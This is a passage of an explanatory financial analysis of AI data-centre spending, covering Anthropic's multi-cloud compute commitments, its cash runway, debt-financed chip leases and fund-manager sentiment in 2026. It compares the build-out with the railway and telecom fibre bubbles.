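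Google and Amazon have much stronger contracts. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November the minimums were $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Spread evenly over each contract's term, the three minimums total about $34 billion a year. The cloud providers still have to deliver the capacity before they are paid, and Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel any block of computing that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

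At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had promised to pay it about $10.8 billion. The firmest part of Anthropic's own commitments is up to 63 times as large.

### If Anthropic's sales stopped growing

About $70.7 billion of the commitments is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects the total to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Its run rate at the end of October 2026 was $81 billion.

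Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales in November raised about $120 billion more. If its revenue stays at $81 billion a year and its costs other than computing stay at about $22 billion, in line with the third quarter, it would use up about $12 billion in the first year and $58 billion a year after that. It would have about $50 billion left at the end of 2030.

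If Anthropic's revenue fell by half and its other costs didn't change, its money would run out in autumn 2029. This calculation ignores interest and taxes, as well as computing contracts without a fixed price, which Anthropic estimates at $150 billion to $175 billion. It also assumes Anthropic keeps its SpaceX computing deal, although leaving it could save up to about $120 billion.

Anthropic could therefore survive several years without growth. It would pay its suppliers largely with shareholders' money, using up about $200 billion, and the shareholders would own a company that hadn't grown. People who bought shares at a price that depends on growth would lose most of their money long before Anthropic missed a payment.

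### Railways and fibre-optic cable

British investors lost heavily on railways in the 1840s, although passengers and factories wanted the lines. Companies expanded the network from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, but never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised. Railway shares fell by about two-thirds from their 1845 peak because companies had built competing lines and spent more than the traffic could repay.

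The telecom boom of the late 1990s is a closer comparison. American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in the five years after Congress opened the market to more competition in 1996. That is roughly $1 trillion in today's prices, an amount the cloud giants now spend in about 16 months.

Much of the money went into fibre-optic cable for the internet. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest builders, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow 16-fold at his rate and about 25,000-fold at WorldCom's. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through the same fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned.

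By common estimates, 85% to 95% of the new fibre lay unused after the crash. Prices for carrying data collapsed, and companies couldn't repay their loans. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Singapore's ST Telemedia later bought a majority of it for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion of debt, after hiding its losses through accounting fraud. Telecom shares lost about $2 trillion in value.

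Even by Odlyzko's estimate, growth was extremely fast, and the internet became as important as the optimists had expected. People later used the cheap fibre to stream video and run cloud services, but most of the companies that had paid for it were no longer there to profit.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI companies are building quickly on forecasts that nobody can check, as telecom companies did. Several may be counting on the same customers. Engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens from the same chips, just as they got more data through the same fibre. In either industry, borrowing makes a mistake worse because loans must be repaid on schedule whether or not customers have arrived.

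The most important difference between AI data centres and the fibre networks of 2001 is that the data centres are full. In 2026, customers were waiting for capacity, and rents for older chips were high.

However, labs use most of their computing for training and research. If they cut back on that work, a full data centre could empty quickly without any customer leaving.

Chips also age much faster than fibre. A company that bought fibre out of bankruptcy could use it for decades, while the buyer of a data centre full of five-year-old AI chips would get little of value apart from the building and the power connection. Investors therefore have less time to wait for demand to catch up. But an oversupply of chips would also end sooner. If companies stopped buying, most of the excess would be obsolete within about five years, and prices could recover.

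The builders are also financially stronger. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large profits from other businesses, which most of the fibre companies didn't have. They can survive a bad investment that would bankrupt a new company, although their shareholders would still lose money.

### Where the money for data centres comes from

The largest cloud companies' operating cash flow no longer comfortably covers their capital spending. Alphabet generated $165 billion in operating cash flow in 2025 and expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. Amazon generated about $140 billion and expects to spend $220 billion. Unless Amazon's operating cash flow grows by more than half in 2026, its free cash flow will be negative, and it will have to borrow or use its savings.

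To raise the rest, most of the cloud giants have sold bonds, and Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a sale of new shares in October, according to a headline in Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Meta wouldn't have to repay that money, so its shareholders would bear the risk.

Other deals put the debt in a separate company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging before Anthropic's listing. The separate company borrows the money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The aim was reportedly to keep the debt off the balance sheet, so an investor who looks only at a company's own loans would miss it.

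According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, lenders accept such deals because they can expect regular payments under a long lease and can take the chips if the payments stop. But Anthropic has no long record of stable cash flow, so Broadcom and Google help to reassure the lenders. Both companies profit when more of these chips are in use.

In the $36 billion deal, Broadcom reportedly provides this help by supporting the value of the chips for holders of the safer notes. The deal has about $31 billion of these notes and $4.5 billion of riskier ones. If Anthropic stopped paying before any of the debt was repaid, and the chips sold for $20 billion, lenders would be $15.5 billion short. Holders of the riskier notes would lose the first $4.5 billion. Holders of the safer notes or Broadcom would bear the other $11 billion, depending on how much support Broadcom had promised.

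Suppliers also invest in Anthropic directly. AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and will supply computing worth more than $20 billion. The other large suppliers may also provide financing, according to Forlini.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay it | Its potential financing or investment | Financing as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related leases | $161 billion (September) | $42 billion | 26% |
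| Google | at least $121 billion | $20 billion | 16% |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | $15 billion | 14% |
| AMD | over $20 billion | up to $5 billion | up to 25% |

Computing's *Anthropic commits to $200bn spending on Google Cloud over five years* asks whether deals like this one are disguised vendor financing, in which the seller lends the buyer money for the purchase. Telecom equipment makers did this in the 1990s. Lucent, the largest in America, promised its customers about $8 billion in loans, and many of those customers went bankrupt.

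The table suggests that at least three-quarters of the money would have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors rather than its suppliers. Circular deals therefore explain only part of the chip and cloud companies' future sales, but they concentrate the risk, because a supplier that finances its customer can lose the sale and the investment at the same time.

### Who would bear the losses

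If AI sales turned out much lower than expected, shareholders in the labs would lose first, because a company has to pay its suppliers and lenders before its owners get anything.

| Who | Protection | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of AI labs | Cash from earlier share sales | Everything they paid |
| Cloud giants | Minimum payments, other customers and other businesses | Rent that labs can't pay, and the value of their stakes in labs |
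| Lenders to companies that own chips | A claim on the chips, and sometimes a supplier's support | The part of the loan that the chips no longer cover |
| Smaller cloud companies and their lenders | Long contracts with customers | The whole business, if one large customer leaves |
| Chip makers | Money they have already received for chips | Future orders, guarantees and stakes in labs |

The big cloud companies depend on very few customers. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in future sales that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of Amazon's contracted cloud sales. Fortune estimated in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $135 billion to $160 billion. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could lose both the sales and the value of its stake. It could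 rent the computers to someone else, but probably for less, since other labs would be struggling too.

Losses can also spread from lenders to labs. Radar Digital reports that some of Anthropic's suppliers need outside loans to buy chips and build data centres. If lenders became nervous, those suppliers might deliver late or not at all. Anthropic would owe them less, but it could run out of computing power while its customers still wanted more.

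Customers would probably gain from a crash, at least at first, because owners of idle data centres would rent out computing cheaply, as the new owners of the fibre networks did. The models could then save companies more money than ever even as most of the original investors lost money.

### Investors' mood in autumn 2026

Investors had worried about AI spending since the summer, but in October they mostly kept buying. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, a net 37% held more technology shares than their benchmark that month, the most since August 2020. JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026) reports that 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% didn't. Shares in the Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell sharply on the day the survey appeared.

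By mid-October, investors were also selling CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI chips. Ma (2026) reports in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default jumped. Bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years, partly because of the Iran war and oil prices. The research firm Gartner warned that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return. That is $1.7 trillion a year over five years, close to the $1.6 trillion a year that the payback calculation gives once spending has built up.

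The mood changed much more in November, when Bank of America surveyed 169 managers who together look after $461 billion.

| Bank of America's survey | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Net share of managers with more technology shares than their benchmark | 37% | 12% |
| Managers who call an AI bubble the biggest risk | 23% | 34% |
| Average share of assets in cash | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The net share of fund managers holding more technology than their benchmark fell by the most since June 2006. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) points out that the 12% figure isn't the share of money in technology. If 40% of managers hold more technology than their benchmark and 28% hold less, the net figure is 12%. Managers could therefore move it a long way with fairly small sales.

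*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 38% of managers saw bonds from the big data-centre builders as the most likely source of a credit crisis, ahead of private lending at 30%. About 52% expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. According to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), managers ranked the cloud companies' ability to carry their debt as the second-largest risk. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) cites a Reuters explanation that investors feared building would slow after the American midterm elections.

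Share prices were falling at the same time. On the day the survey came out, the German fund commentary *Abschied vom KI-Rausch* (Böhmer, 2026) described Nvidia's rapid fall as an early sign that the AI boom was weakening. Yet two days later Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had proposed, so investors hadn't turned against AI in general. Even after selling, the managers in the survey still held a larger share of technology stocks than their benchmarks, and only 3% expected a recession.

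Some investors think these fears are overblown. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that people had read every sign of weakness over the past three years as the end of the boom, only for shares to reach new highs. The S&P 500 had gained almost 120% in four years by October, so investors who sold at the first warning would have missed a large gain. The index would have to fall by about 55% to erase that gain.

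Greenhaus also considers CoreWeave one of the riskiest companies in the build-out and a poor guide to the others. Strong earnings at chip suppliers such as TSMC support his view, since they show that customers are still ordering. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said its contracts were more than enough to carry its debt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company needed no financial support. Both have an interest in saying so, as Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips.

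Albergotti also doubts that mounting debt will end the boom. But chip orders are a weak answer to the timing problem, because telecom equipment makers also had full order books until their customers ran out of money. Greenhaus doesn't expect AI companies to be able to finance themselves indefinitely if interest rates keep rising, though he didn't know whether rates had already reached the breaking point or were still 0.25 or 0.5 percentage points below it. In the payback calculation, a half-point rise increases the cash that five-year equipment must earn by only about 1%. The same rise matters much more to a company like CoreWeave, which must keep borrowing to build and can fail as soon as lenders refuse, even if its data centres are full.
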